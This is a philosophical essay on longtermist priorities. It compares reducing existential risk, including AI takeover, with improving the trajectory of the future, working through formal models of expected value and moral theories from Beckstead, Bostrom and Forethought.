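In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted Bostrom's view that the far future matters most, but doubted that reducing existential risk is therefore the best way to help it. He pointed out that a good deed can have several effects. Saving a child's life helps the child and may also slightly speed up the country's economic development. Occasionally a deed also changes what Beckstead calls the world's trajectory, the broad course of things like wealth, happiness, technology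 and culture over time.

Edison's light bulb mostly sped up progress, because someone else would soon have invented one. The US Constitution changed the world's trajectory, because the men who wrote it could easily have written something different and it is now hard to amend. Preventing human extinction would be an extreme trajectory change, and saving a much-loved species of dolphin would be a far smaller one.

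Bostrom had argued that direct benefits and faster development matter less in themselves than existential risk. Beckstead found this argument plausible but noticed that it includes no comparison between existential risk and smaller trajectory changes. If the future is astronomically valuable, making all of it slightly better is astronomically valuable too. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, making the whole future one millionth better is worth as much as 10 billion lives, a hundred times the expected value of cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point. Preventing a certain extinction would be better than either, but Beckstead argued that a problem's size is only a weak reason to work on it.

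He therefore proposed more broadly that what matters most is how our actions change the trajectory, and that existential catastrophe is one such change. He thought this favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political systems, because nobody can list in advance all the small changes that might last.

In an e-mail that Beckstead published under his post, Bostrom replied that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it until only "maximise expected good" is left, a result he called "perfect sterility". He added that being permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so his category covers many trajectory changes. He also said that Maxipok is neutral on whether broad or narrow methods reduce existential risk best.

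Bostrom also said the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they vary continuously over a wide range, people need "a more complicated calculation". He thought many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best course over time, which would make a sharp division more likely. But he conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and the value of the future with them.

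Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. He held that the size of the future cannot by itself establish that reducing existential risk comes first, unless people can be highly confident that surviving civilisations end up close to the best outcome. That seems right, but Bostrom was also right that the broader principle gives less guidance, because it requires comparing catastrophes with smaller changes but includes no method for doing so.

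### Splitting a gain into two parts

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi set out a way to make the comparison in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value from x is

gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and Pb is the baseline probability without it. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future with and without the action, given that no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe counts as 0, so the expected value of the future is PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. Subtracting PbKb from PxKx and rearranging gives the two terms.

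The first term, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, the part of the gain that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, and the baseline is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and getting a future worth 0.4. An action raises the chance to 81 per cent and the value to 0.41. The higher chance adds 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, which is the action's existential impact. The higher value adds 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081, which is its trajectory impact. The one-point increase in value therefore adds about twice as much as the one-point increase in probability. If the baseline chance of avoiding catastrophe were only 20 per cent, the increase in probability would add more, because a better future counts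 only if catastrophe is avoided.

### Giving a disempowered future its own value

Assigning the catastrophe a value of 0 fits extinction better than disempowerment. MacAskill himself has said that humans survive in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, and that AI settles the stars in nearly all of them. He concludes that AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

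Let D be the value of a disempowered future, and let Px and Pb now be the probabilities of avoiding disempowerment. Leaving extinction aside, the gain becomes

gain = (Px − Pb)(Kb − D) + Px(Kx − Kb)

The gain from preventing disempowerment is now only the difference in value between the human-run future and the AI-run one. In the example, the first term stays at 0.004 if D is 0, falls to 0.001 if D is 0.3, and rises to 0.006 if D is −0.2. The second term remains 0.0081. People who agree about how likely AI takeover is, and about how much an action would reduce the risk, can therefore still disagree sixfold about the value of that reduction, because estimates of D vary widely. They disagree less about the action's total gain, which ranges from 0.0091 to 0.0141.

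Under this formula, someone who expects a human-run future to be worth −0.1 has no reason to prevent painless extinction, which is worth 0, but still has a reason to prevent an AI takeover worth −0.3.

Both formulas leave out actions that improve the disempowered future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) suggests that developers try to give AI systems values that would lead even a superintelligence that escaped control to produce a good future. Including such actions requires a third term, (1 − Px)(Dx − Db), where Dx and Db are the values of the disempowered future with and without the action, and Db replaces D in the first term. If disempowerment has a probability of 20 per cent, raising the value of the disempowered future from 0 to 0.05 gains 0.01. Lowering the probability by 2.5 percentage points gains the same amount when the human-run future is worth 0.4.

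An AI takeover can be worse than extinction, even if the AI creates no suffering, because the AI could take space that aliens would otherwise have used well. Forethought thinks there may be about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Suppose the reachable universe would be worth 0.1 if humans, aliens or both settled all of it. Suppose also that aliens would eventually settle half of it if humanity died out, but only a quarter if a civilisation from Earth expanded, because the two would split that half evenly. With humans in charge, the total is 0.1. Extinction would reduce it to 0.05, a loss of half. An AI that makes nothing of value would hold three-quarters of the universe and leave aliens a quarter, reducing the total to 0.025, a loss of three-quarters.

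### A world government that lowers the risk

Forethought's Strong World Government example shows that existential and trajectory impact can have opposite signs. In the example, small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone. If states form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 per cent to 0. But the new government reduces cultural and moral diversity and permanently increases authoritarian control, which makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

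If we count the future without the world government as worth 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net change is −0.04, so forming the government makes the future worse in expectation. Under Maxipok, forming it is still the right choice, and would be even if the loss were 40 per cent, as long as a loss of that size did not itself count as an existential catastrophe.

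The example depends on the 1 per cent risk lasting for only one century while the 5 per cent loss lasts for ever. If the risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving without the government would fall to about 94 per cent after six centuries, and the government would be the better choice, assuming that nearly all the value lies further ahead. A defender of Maxipok could therefore say that real threats of this kind rarely last just a hundred years. That would answer this version of the case, but the same problem returns whenever the lasting loss is larger than the total risk removed.

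### Survival times flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a simpler model to compare whole problems instead of single actions. In this model, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with roughly no value. F, or Flourishing, is how good the future will be if humanity does avoid one, as a fraction of the best feasible future.

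He suggests that S is above 80 per cent and F below 10 per cent. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise its value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the best feasible future certain given survival would raise it from 0.08 to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as eliminating all risk of catastrophe.

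Perfect flourishing is hardly a realistic goal, so Forethought also compares the gain from one extra percentage point of flourishing with the gain from one extra percentage point of survival. The table shows how many times more is at stake in flourishing than in survival.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Solving each problem completely | Adding one percentage point to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
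| 80% | 10% | 36 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times | 99 times |

The arithmetic favours flourishing when S is larger than F, and survival when F is larger. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, warns that the argument fails for anyone who thinks doom is very likely. Seth Herd, commenting on the paper, objects that nobody who studies AI alignment closely can put the risk of disaster below 10 per cent. This objection matters less than it seems to, because even if humanity had only an even chance of surviving, solving flourishing would gain nine times as much as solving survival, as long as F stayed at 10 per cent. If surviving civilisations were instead expected to achieve 90 per cent of the possible value, the ratio would be reversed.

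Another commenter objects that surviving this century is not enough, because humanity could still go extinct in the next. MacAskill replies that later risks reduce the value of survival and flourishing equally. The model multiplies both by the probability of surviving future centuries, which cancels out when they are compared. This holds only if today's actions cannot change the later risks, which is a simplifying assumption of the model.

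In the model, disempowerment by valueless AI counts as not surviving and has a value of 0. Forethought concedes that a takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly 0, so it counts any future within 0.1 percentage points (0.001) of 0 as a failure to survive. An AI-run future worth 0.02 is twenty times that limit, so humanity would count as surviving, and work to prevent such a takeover would count as work on flourishing.

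If the missing 20 per cent consists entirely of AI-run futures worth 0.02, preventing all of them would gain 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.02) = 0.016, only slightly less than before. But by the strict definition humanity would be certain to survive, so the whole problem of AI takeover would count under flourishing instead of survival. The ratio of 36 to 1 can therefore show that bad human-run futures are a larger problem than AI takeover only if AI-run futures are counted under survival.

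The value of survival also depends on which worlds people save. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 19 per cent, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and flourishing of 1 per cent. On average, the risk is 20 per cent and flourishing is 10 per cent. But if a catastrophe would have happened without someone's intervention, the world is 95 per cent likely to be badly run, and its expected flourishing is 1.9 per cent. Saving it is then worth about a fifth as much as saving a world with the average flourishing of 10 per cent.

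It is unclear whether dangerous worlds are worse in other ways. One commenter argues that competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also produced much of humanity's progress, so the worlds in most danger might be the ones that would do best. Another says his estimate of the risk depends on things like how hard alignment is, which has little to do with how well people would later use the galaxies. MacAskill answers that if one person's effort made the difference, alignment was not impossibly hard, and a better-run world would probably have made that effort anyway. His answer is more convincing for a neglected, fairly simple safeguard than for a technical problem that even a well-run world might have failed to solve.

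### The gap and the spread

MacAskill's model uses only the average value of the futures in which humanity survives. An average of 0.4 could mean that all those futures are worth about 0.4, or that some are worth 0.1 and others 0.8. People could gain much by steering from one of these futures to a better one only in the second case.

The gap is the difference in value between a disempowered future and the average of the other futures. The spread is how much those other futures differ in value among themselves. In an illustration with invented figures, disempowerment has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.02. The remaining probability is divided equally among three other futures, worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 in one case and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other.

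Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the value of the future could differ from what people expect. It divides exactly into a part due to the gap and a part due to the spread:

variance = p(1 − p)(K − D)² + (1 − p)σ²

Here p is the probability of disempowerment, K is the average value of the other futures, D is the value of the disempowered future, and σ² is the variance in value among the other futures.

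| | Others worth 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 | Others worth 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the others | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Variance due to the gap | 0.023 | 0.097 |
| Variance due to the spread | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| Gain from ruling out disempowerment | 0.076 | 0.156 |
| Gain from turning all the others into the best one | 0.32 | 0.08 |

When the futures are varied, the differences among them account for three times as much of the variance as the gap does. When they are similar, the gap accounts for about 18 times as much as the differences do. The assumptions about AI takeover are the same in both columns. Two people could therefore agree on the probability and value of disempowerment, but disagree about whether it is the main thing at stake or a side issue, only because they disagree about how much human-run futures vary.

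The gains at the bottom of the table show the same pattern as the variances but are less lopsided, because squaring exaggerates large differences. In the first column, securing the best of the other futures is worth about four times as much as ruling out disempowerment, and in the second, about half as much.

A higher probability of disempowerment also increases the share of the variance that comes from the gap. The spread among the other futures accounts for more of the variance than the gap only if their standard deviation, σ, is larger than the gap multiplied by the square root of p, the probability of disempowerment. At a probability of 20 per cent, σ has to be more than about 45 per cent of the gap, and at 50 per cent, more than about 71 per cent.

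### Why a large spread may be out of reach

A large spread in value among good futures doesn't show that anyone can make the better ones more likely. Lottery prizes also vary enormously, but a ticket holder has no influence over the draw.

Some of the spread in value among futures may come from facts that people can investigate but not change. For example, whether a digital civilisation is wonderful or empty may depend on whether computers can be conscious. Other differences may depend on choices that later generations will make for their own reasons, whatever anyone does now.

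Even where people today do have influence, they may not know whether it will make things better or worse. As Beckstead points out, no one could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. The framers of the US Constitution could tell that their decisions would matter for a long time, but they would have struggled to predict which measures would do the most good.

The spread determines how much the odds among the other futures would have to shift to match a given reduction in the risk of disempowerment. Suppose an action lowers that risk from 20 per cent to 19. With the varied futures, this raises expected value by 0.0038. Matching that gain would require moving about 0.7 percentage points of the probability, conditional on humans keeping control, from the future worth 0.1 to the one worth 0.8. With the similar futures, the same reduction in risk raises expected value by 0.0078, and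 matching it would require moving nearly five percentage points from the worst of the three futures to the best.

Whether moving 0.7 points is easier than cutting the risk by one point is a practical question, and MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest argument against his own view. Beckstead's warning about large problems counts against MacAskill's ratio of 36 to 1, just as it counted against Bostrom's 10^16 lives. It also applies to the gap, since AI takeover could be a terrible loss that no available action makes less likely.

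### From Dichotomy to Maxipok

Bostrom suggests that likely futures are either very good or very bad. If so, most of the spread in value among good futures disappears. Forethought makes this idea precise in a claim called Dichotomy, which holds that the difference life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution, whatever we do. Much of the probability lies near zero, much lies around one high value, and very little lies in between. Dichotomy also holds that no action can move the outcome outside these two clusters.

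That last part is needed because futures might form two clusters by default even though people could create something in the middle. For example, there might be an even chance of a human-run future worth 1 or an AI-run future worth 0, while a deal with the AI systems would guarantee a shared future worth 0.4. If a future worth 0.4 does not count as a catastrophe, the deal is the better choice under Maxipok because it removes all the existential risk. But the expected value without the deal is 0.5, which is 0.1 higher.

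Dichotomy is stronger than anything Bostrom said in his e-mail, where he claimed only that his concept is more useful the more sharply futures divide. Forethought admits that Dichotomy looks implausible at first. A well-meaning permanent dictator might create a superb society and a malicious one might create a hellish society, and it is hard to see why nothing in between could happen.

Even if Dichotomy is true, Maxipok also requires that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster, and that any gain from moving within a cluster is very small compared with the difference between the clusters. If both are true, trajectory impact can add very little, so an action that is close to the best overall must get nearly all its value from existential impact.

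Forethought states the conclusion as a precise version of Maxipok: in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the largest possible overall gain might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the largest possible existential impact. This is more demanding than a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes leads to the wrong action.

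Forethought calls the two extra premises fairly innocuous and does not dispute them, but a "meaningful" reduction in risk has to be quite large for the argument to work. Suppose the upper cluster runs from 0.98 to 1, so that its width is tiny compared with its distance from zero, and the chance of reaching it is 80 per cent. Moving from the bottom of the cluster to the top would gain 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would gain only about 0.01, and lowering it by ten would gain about 0.1. So Maxipok follows only if differences within the upper cluster are small compared with both the distance between the clusters and what people can gain by reducing the risk.

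To get from Maxipok to a priority on preventing disempowerment takes one more premise, that AI-run futures belong in the lower cluster.

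## How close to the best an ordinary good future comes

Whether an ordinary good future falls in Dichotomy's upper cluster depends on how value grows as a civilisation gains resources, and on how much better the best use of those resources is than a typical one. Moral theories differ on both, so the same future can be worth 80 per cent of the best feasible value on one theory and 0.01 per cent on another.

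The usual test case is a future that Forethought calls Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, on Earth or beyond it if they choose. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. MacAskill and Assadi say that, by their own common-sense intuitions, they would not trade this future for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better future, however good.

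On a single scale with extinction at 0, refusing that gamble shows only that a person values Common-sense utopia at more than a thousandth of the best future. To value it at more than half, they must also prefer it to a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles like these to measure value. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future is near-best, or a eutopia, if it is worth at least 0.9, and mostly great if at least 0.5. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it rates many of the futures in which humanity survives as mostly great, and "fussy" if it rates very few that way, say less than 1 per cent. For this test, they assume people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

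### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to make Common-sense utopia nearly as good as anything could be is to put a ceiling on value. Forethought writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is person i's wellbeing in that outcome, counted as 0 if the person never exists. The function f rises with total wellbeing but never passes some limit. For example, f(W) = W / (W + 1), where W is total wellbeing, has a ceiling of 1. If Common-sense utopia contains 4 units of wellbeing, it is worth 4/5, or 0.8. A future with ten times as much wellbeing is worth 40/41, or about 0.98.

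A ceiling on value also helps with the St Petersburg paradox, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. If value is proportional to the prize, the game has infinite expected value, so it is worth playing at any price, even though it usually pays very little. If value has a ceiling, then for any given price, some chances of winning are too small for any prize to justify paying it.

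If the ceiling is low, most human-run futures are worth about the same, as Dichotomy requires. But comfortable disempowerment then falls in the upper cluster with them, because Common-sense utopia needs the resources of only one star. Suppose AI systems took every other star, made nothing good or bad with them, and let humans live in Common-sense utopia around the sun. The formula would still give that future 0.8. A person would rank it well below a human-run future only if they counted freedom, consent or attachment to human projects as a large part of the value at stake, in addition to how well people's lives go.

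Forethought has several objections to using a ceiling in defence of Dichotomy. One is that the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that the world is not near it already, or protecting the future would gain little. If history so far had produced 9 units of wellbeing in the example above, the world would already be at 0.9. Adding the 4 units of Common-sense utopia would then gain only about 0.03.

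The same sum shows a second problem, which philosophers call a failure of separability. How much good an act does today depends on how well people lived in ancient societies and how well aliens live in other galaxies. It seems absurd that anyone would need to know this before deciding what to do.

The existence of aliens could also make the ceiling irrelevant. The universe may be infinite, or at least vastly larger than the part we can see, and it probably contains a great many other civilisations. If they already contribute 1,000 units of wellbeing, Common-sense utopia adds about 0.000004 to the total, and a future with ten times as much wellbeing adds almost ten times that. The curve is nearly a straight line over such a small range, so someone who accepts the ceiling should act much as if there were none.

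This depends on how quickly the function levels off. Forethought's own example of a bounded function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), levels off much faster. If tanh is scaled so that Common-sense utopia on its own is worth 0.8, the larger future adds only an eighth more than Common-sense utopia does, however many aliens there are. The objection therefore works against curves that level off slowly and ceilings far higher than anything humanity could reach, but not against every bounded view.

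Another way to avoid the problem is to cap the value of the difference humanity makes and ignore the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can rank one act above a second even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

### Suffering without a floor

The most serious objection concerns suffering, because it is hard to believe that badness has a limit even if goodness does. In what Forethought calls Common-sense Infernotopia, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can let this happen, or can deploy a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly first or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, deploying the technology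 is better only when the painless end is more than 90 per cent likely. (The essay gives the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, which is right for the chance of the larger hell.) Many people would find this threshold roughly right, though they wouldn't think a utopia ten times the size was anything like ten times as good.

If the value of the future has a low upper limit and no lower limit, humanity's survival looks bad in expectation. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If Common-sense utopia around one star is worth 1 and is already close to the upper limit, the best possible outcome is also worth about 1. If torment around one star is as bad as that utopia is good, torment around every star is worth about −10^22. Even a one in 10^21 chance of torment around every star lowers expected value by about 10, ten times what the best outcome could add. On this theory, one of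 the best things to do might be to promote human extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends. The conclusion might not follow if aliens would settle the same stars and be more likely than humans to fill them with suffering.

One reply is that vast numbers of lives worse than death are very unlikely, because beings who could end such lives would do so. The main exception would be suffering created deliberately as a threat against people who care about it. This is a reason to think hellish futures are less likely, but farmed animals cannot end their lives, and anyone who built software workers to feel pain would have little reason to let them stop. The reply would also have to show that the probability is below about one in 10^22, and nobody can be that confident about the far future. Theories on which no amount of wellbeing can make up for severe enough suffering would count against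 survival even more readily. *The weight of suffering* (2022) derives that view of suffering from intuitively plausible principles.

Adding a floor creates a different problem. In a world already close to the floor, any amount of extra torment would make things only slightly worse, so under the theory it could be right to add the torment to gain a little of something good.

Bounded theories also have to specify how goods and bads combine. A theory can add them separately, applying the function to the total goods and the total bads and then subtracting the second result from the first. Or it can add them jointly, subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the function. Suppose the function is W / (W + 1), and people can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad. The first option is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, when added separately and 9/10 when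 added jointly. The second is worth 5/6, or about 0.83, either way, so it ranks higher only when goods and bads are added separately.

A theory that adds up goods and bads separately, each with its own limit, is extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose Common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the ceiling on goods, and one star system's worth of suffering is equally far towards the floor on bads. A civilisation that fills 10^22 star systems with flourishing lives, but devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to suffering, would then fall short of mostly great. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares such fractions with the world's wealth of about $400 trillion. One part in 10^22 of that is about four millionths of a cent.

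Adding goods and bads jointly avoids this but lets the value of an enormous future depend on one star. If millions of galaxies of torment exactly cancelled out millions of galaxies of happiness, the total would be zero, and adding one star with a Common-sense utopia around it would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this result strange but conclude that only theories of this kind, with a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution, are really easygoing.

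Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that easygoing views are probably wrong because most types of theory are fussy. This is only weak evidence, since some types may be far more plausible than others. Many people strongly prefer a guaranteed Common-sense utopia to a coin toss between the best future and extinction, and a fussy theory has to explain why they are mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people tend to think life would be almost perfect if only they had some particular thing, then raise their standards once they get it, and that they may be making the same mistake about utopia. That could explain some of the preference, but the higher standards could just as easily be the mistaken ones.

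### Theories with no ceiling

If value has no upper limit, the simplest assumption is that it grows in proportion to resources, so that two equally well-run galaxies are worth twice as much as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside theories on which value grows faster than resources, because these imply that it is worth taking a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside theories on which value grows without limit but at a slowing rate, because these have most of the problems of both other kinds.

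They count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect, five times Nesov's estimate of the number within reach. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia, around a single star, would achieve far less.

On a proportional theory, a happy humanity that chose to stay in the solar system would lose about as much value as one that AI systems confined there. If permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe because it leaves humans a trivial share of the universe, a free decision not to settle space should count as one too. A defender of human control can answer that people who keep the power to settle space might change their minds, but the value of that power then depends on how likely they are to use it and what they would do with the galaxies.

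The answer also depends on whether anyone should hope for very risky gambles. A proportional theory ranks a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. People who accept such a theory need not think anyone should take the gamble, since there may be moral rules against risking other people's lives. Many people would still reject a theory that ranks the gamble higher.

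### How one flaw can lose most of the value

A large civilisation could still use its resources badly in ways that few of its members would notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a long list of possible mistakes, and in many cases a choice that one moral view requires is catastrophic according to another. If only pleasure matters, a future full of blissful minds with no friendships, knowledge or independence might be close to perfect, while a future of rich, varied lives might waste most of its resources. If friendships, knowledge and independence matter too, the blissful future might be nearly worthless.

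Some of these choices concern human control directly. If society treats digital minds as property, it may wrong an enormous number of beings. If it gives them the vote, they may multiply faster than humans and soon be in control. Someone who thinks human values have special importance would see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile, even if nobody had seized power and every election had been fair. But denying digital minds the vote might be the greater loss to someone who gives them the same moral standing as people.

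Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several such factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A civilisation that does fairly well on six factors, scoring 0.7 on each, is worth 0.7^6, or about 0.12. Six scores of 0.9 give 0.53. A single very low score removes nearly all the value. In an example from MacAskill, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

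One model of how the value of futures might be spread multiplies five factors, each drawn at random and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth about 0.48. If we treat a future worth 0.48 as the best feasible one, fewer than 2 per cent of futures in the model are at least half as good.

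This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be good at sharing out resources. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures would reach half the best feasible value. Some goods may also make up for a lack of others, as when a less varied civilisation is happier, and multiplying the scores allows less of this than adding them does. So the model shows how most of the value could be lost without any obvious disaster, but it gives little idea of how likely that is.

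On this model, halving any factor halves the value of the future, whether that factor is self-government or the treatment of digital minds. Losing control would therefore be a flaw like any other if it lowered only one factor, but worse if it lowered many at once or prevented people from ever correcting them. AI systems that kept humans out of government but treated every mind well might produce a better future than humans who kept power but got several other factors wrong.

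### Extremity of the best

Another defence of Dichotomy holds that the best use of resources yields far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. Forethought calls this claim "extremity of the best", and calls whatever yields the most value per unit "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most intense pleasure for the energy it uses.

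Forethought's exact definition starts from the likely uses of resources if humanity doesn't go extinct soon. The top group contains every use that is at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient of them, where efficiency is value per unit of resources. The ordinary group leaves out every use with zero or negative value, and every use at least 90 per cent as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the best holds if

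average efficiency of the ordinary group < (1/1,000) × average efficiency of the top group

A common argument for the claim is that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. That is probably true, but almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car either, and General Motors still makes them. The relevant comparison is with the arrangements that future people or AI systems are likely to make on purpose.

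It is also not enough to say that a few uses of resources will be much better than the rest, as a few people are much richer than the rest. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support, so it also limits how much value they can produce, if value comes from conscious experience and experience comes from computation. Some uses do harm, so their value is negative, which many of the standard formulas for lopsided distributions don't allow. Whether the ratio reaches 1,000 depends on details that nobody can yet estimate.

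Most of the evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky described moments before his epileptic seizures for which a person might give ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either would have made the trade. In a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second, and many gave much higher ratios. That suggests a large range at the top, but a ratio of two is far below a thousand, and people may not be able to put reliable numbers on remembered intensity.

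Research on perception gives some evidence the other way. Under the Weber-Fechner law, the perceived strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength, so each doubling of a light's strength makes it look brighter by about the same amount. Pleasant feelings may follow a similar law, which would make extreme pleasures rarer and less extreme. But the law might hold only within one kind of experience, not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

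Forethought also asks readers to imagine ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives, and to consider two offers in exchange. The first is a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years with no wellbeing on balance. The second is three days of the best possible experience, followed by nearly ten years with no wellbeing on balance. Many people would refuse both. The second offer involves no risk, so dislike of risk cannot explain refusing it. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so refusing suggests that the best possible experience is at most about a thousand times as good as the best that people have now.

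These choices are weaker evidence against extremity of the best than they look, because they compare the best possible experience with the peaks of a human life, while the definition compares it with ordinary uses of resources. If the peaks are ten times as good as an ordinary use, the best possible experience would need to be only a little over a hundred times as good as the peaks to meet the definition.

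Human lives may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. Evolution didn't shape people to be happy. In minutes, an accident can end a person's chances of having children, but nothing that quick can increase them nearly as much, so it makes sense that people feel terrible pain more easily than great joy. Minds with a different origin might feel joys as intense as the worst human pain. If value lies in satisfied desires, or in goods such as the appreciation of beauty, it is even harder to compare the best cases with ordinary ones. Forethought therefore takes no side on whether the best is far better than the ordinary.

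Even if extremity of the best is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill could still be right that a mostly great future is hard to reach, since their view requires much less. If a typical human-run civilisation used its resources 5 per cent as well as possible, extremity of the best would be false, but the civilisation would still be far from mostly great. Futures worth 2, 5, 10 and 30 per cent of the best might all be realistic, and moving from one to another could matter a great deal.

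If extremity of the best is true, futures may well fall into two clusters, but the upper one would contain only near-best futures. Most futures in which humans succeed would be in the lower one, along with disempowerment and extinction. Even a free and happy civilisation that spread across the universe would be worth less than a thousandth of the best future if it didn't make valorium.

Suppose a near-best future is worth 1, and an ordinary future is worth 0.001 if humans run it and 0 if AI systems do. Replacing an ordinary AI-run future with an ordinary human-run one gains 0.001, while raising the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point gains about ten times as much. Keeping humans in control could still matter greatly as a means to a near-best future. If humans had a 5 per cent chance of reaching one and AI systems had a 1 per cent chance, preventing AI takeover would gain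 about 0.04, almost all of it from the extra chance of a near-best future. The argument for human control would depend on the claim that humans are more likely than AI systems to find the best use of resources and to want it.

People could love their lives in a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible one. The low score only reflects how much better the best feasible future would be. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best makes it sound barren, when our own world with all the pain removed might score just as low.

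### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Nobody can be sure which of these theories is correct, so an obvious response is to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three theories and invented values. On the theory with no limits, they give Common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 to stand for a very small number.

| Outcome | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
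|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Someone who finds the three theories equally likely gets an average of about 0.53 for Common-sense utopia. But that average assumes the step from extinction to the best feasible future is equally important on every theory, which the theories don't require. Each theory determines only the ratios between its own differences in value, so multiplying every number in one column by a thousand would describe the same theory but give it a thousand times as much influence on the average.

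Comparing the theories requires a common scale. One option is to assume that the difference in value between the worst and best futures, or between the worst future and extinction, is the same on every theory. Another is to give every theory the same variance across possible outcomes, so that no theory has more at stake overall than another. A third is to pick two familiar situations, such as the actual world with and without a stubbed toe, and assume that the difference in value between them is the same on every theory.

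Moorhouse and MacAskill object to any scale fixed by the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If the best feasible future fixed the scale, someone who heard this should have cut the unlimited theory's influence on decisions about familiar things to less than a billionth of what it was. It would be very odd for a theory to lose influence because more turned out to be at stake.

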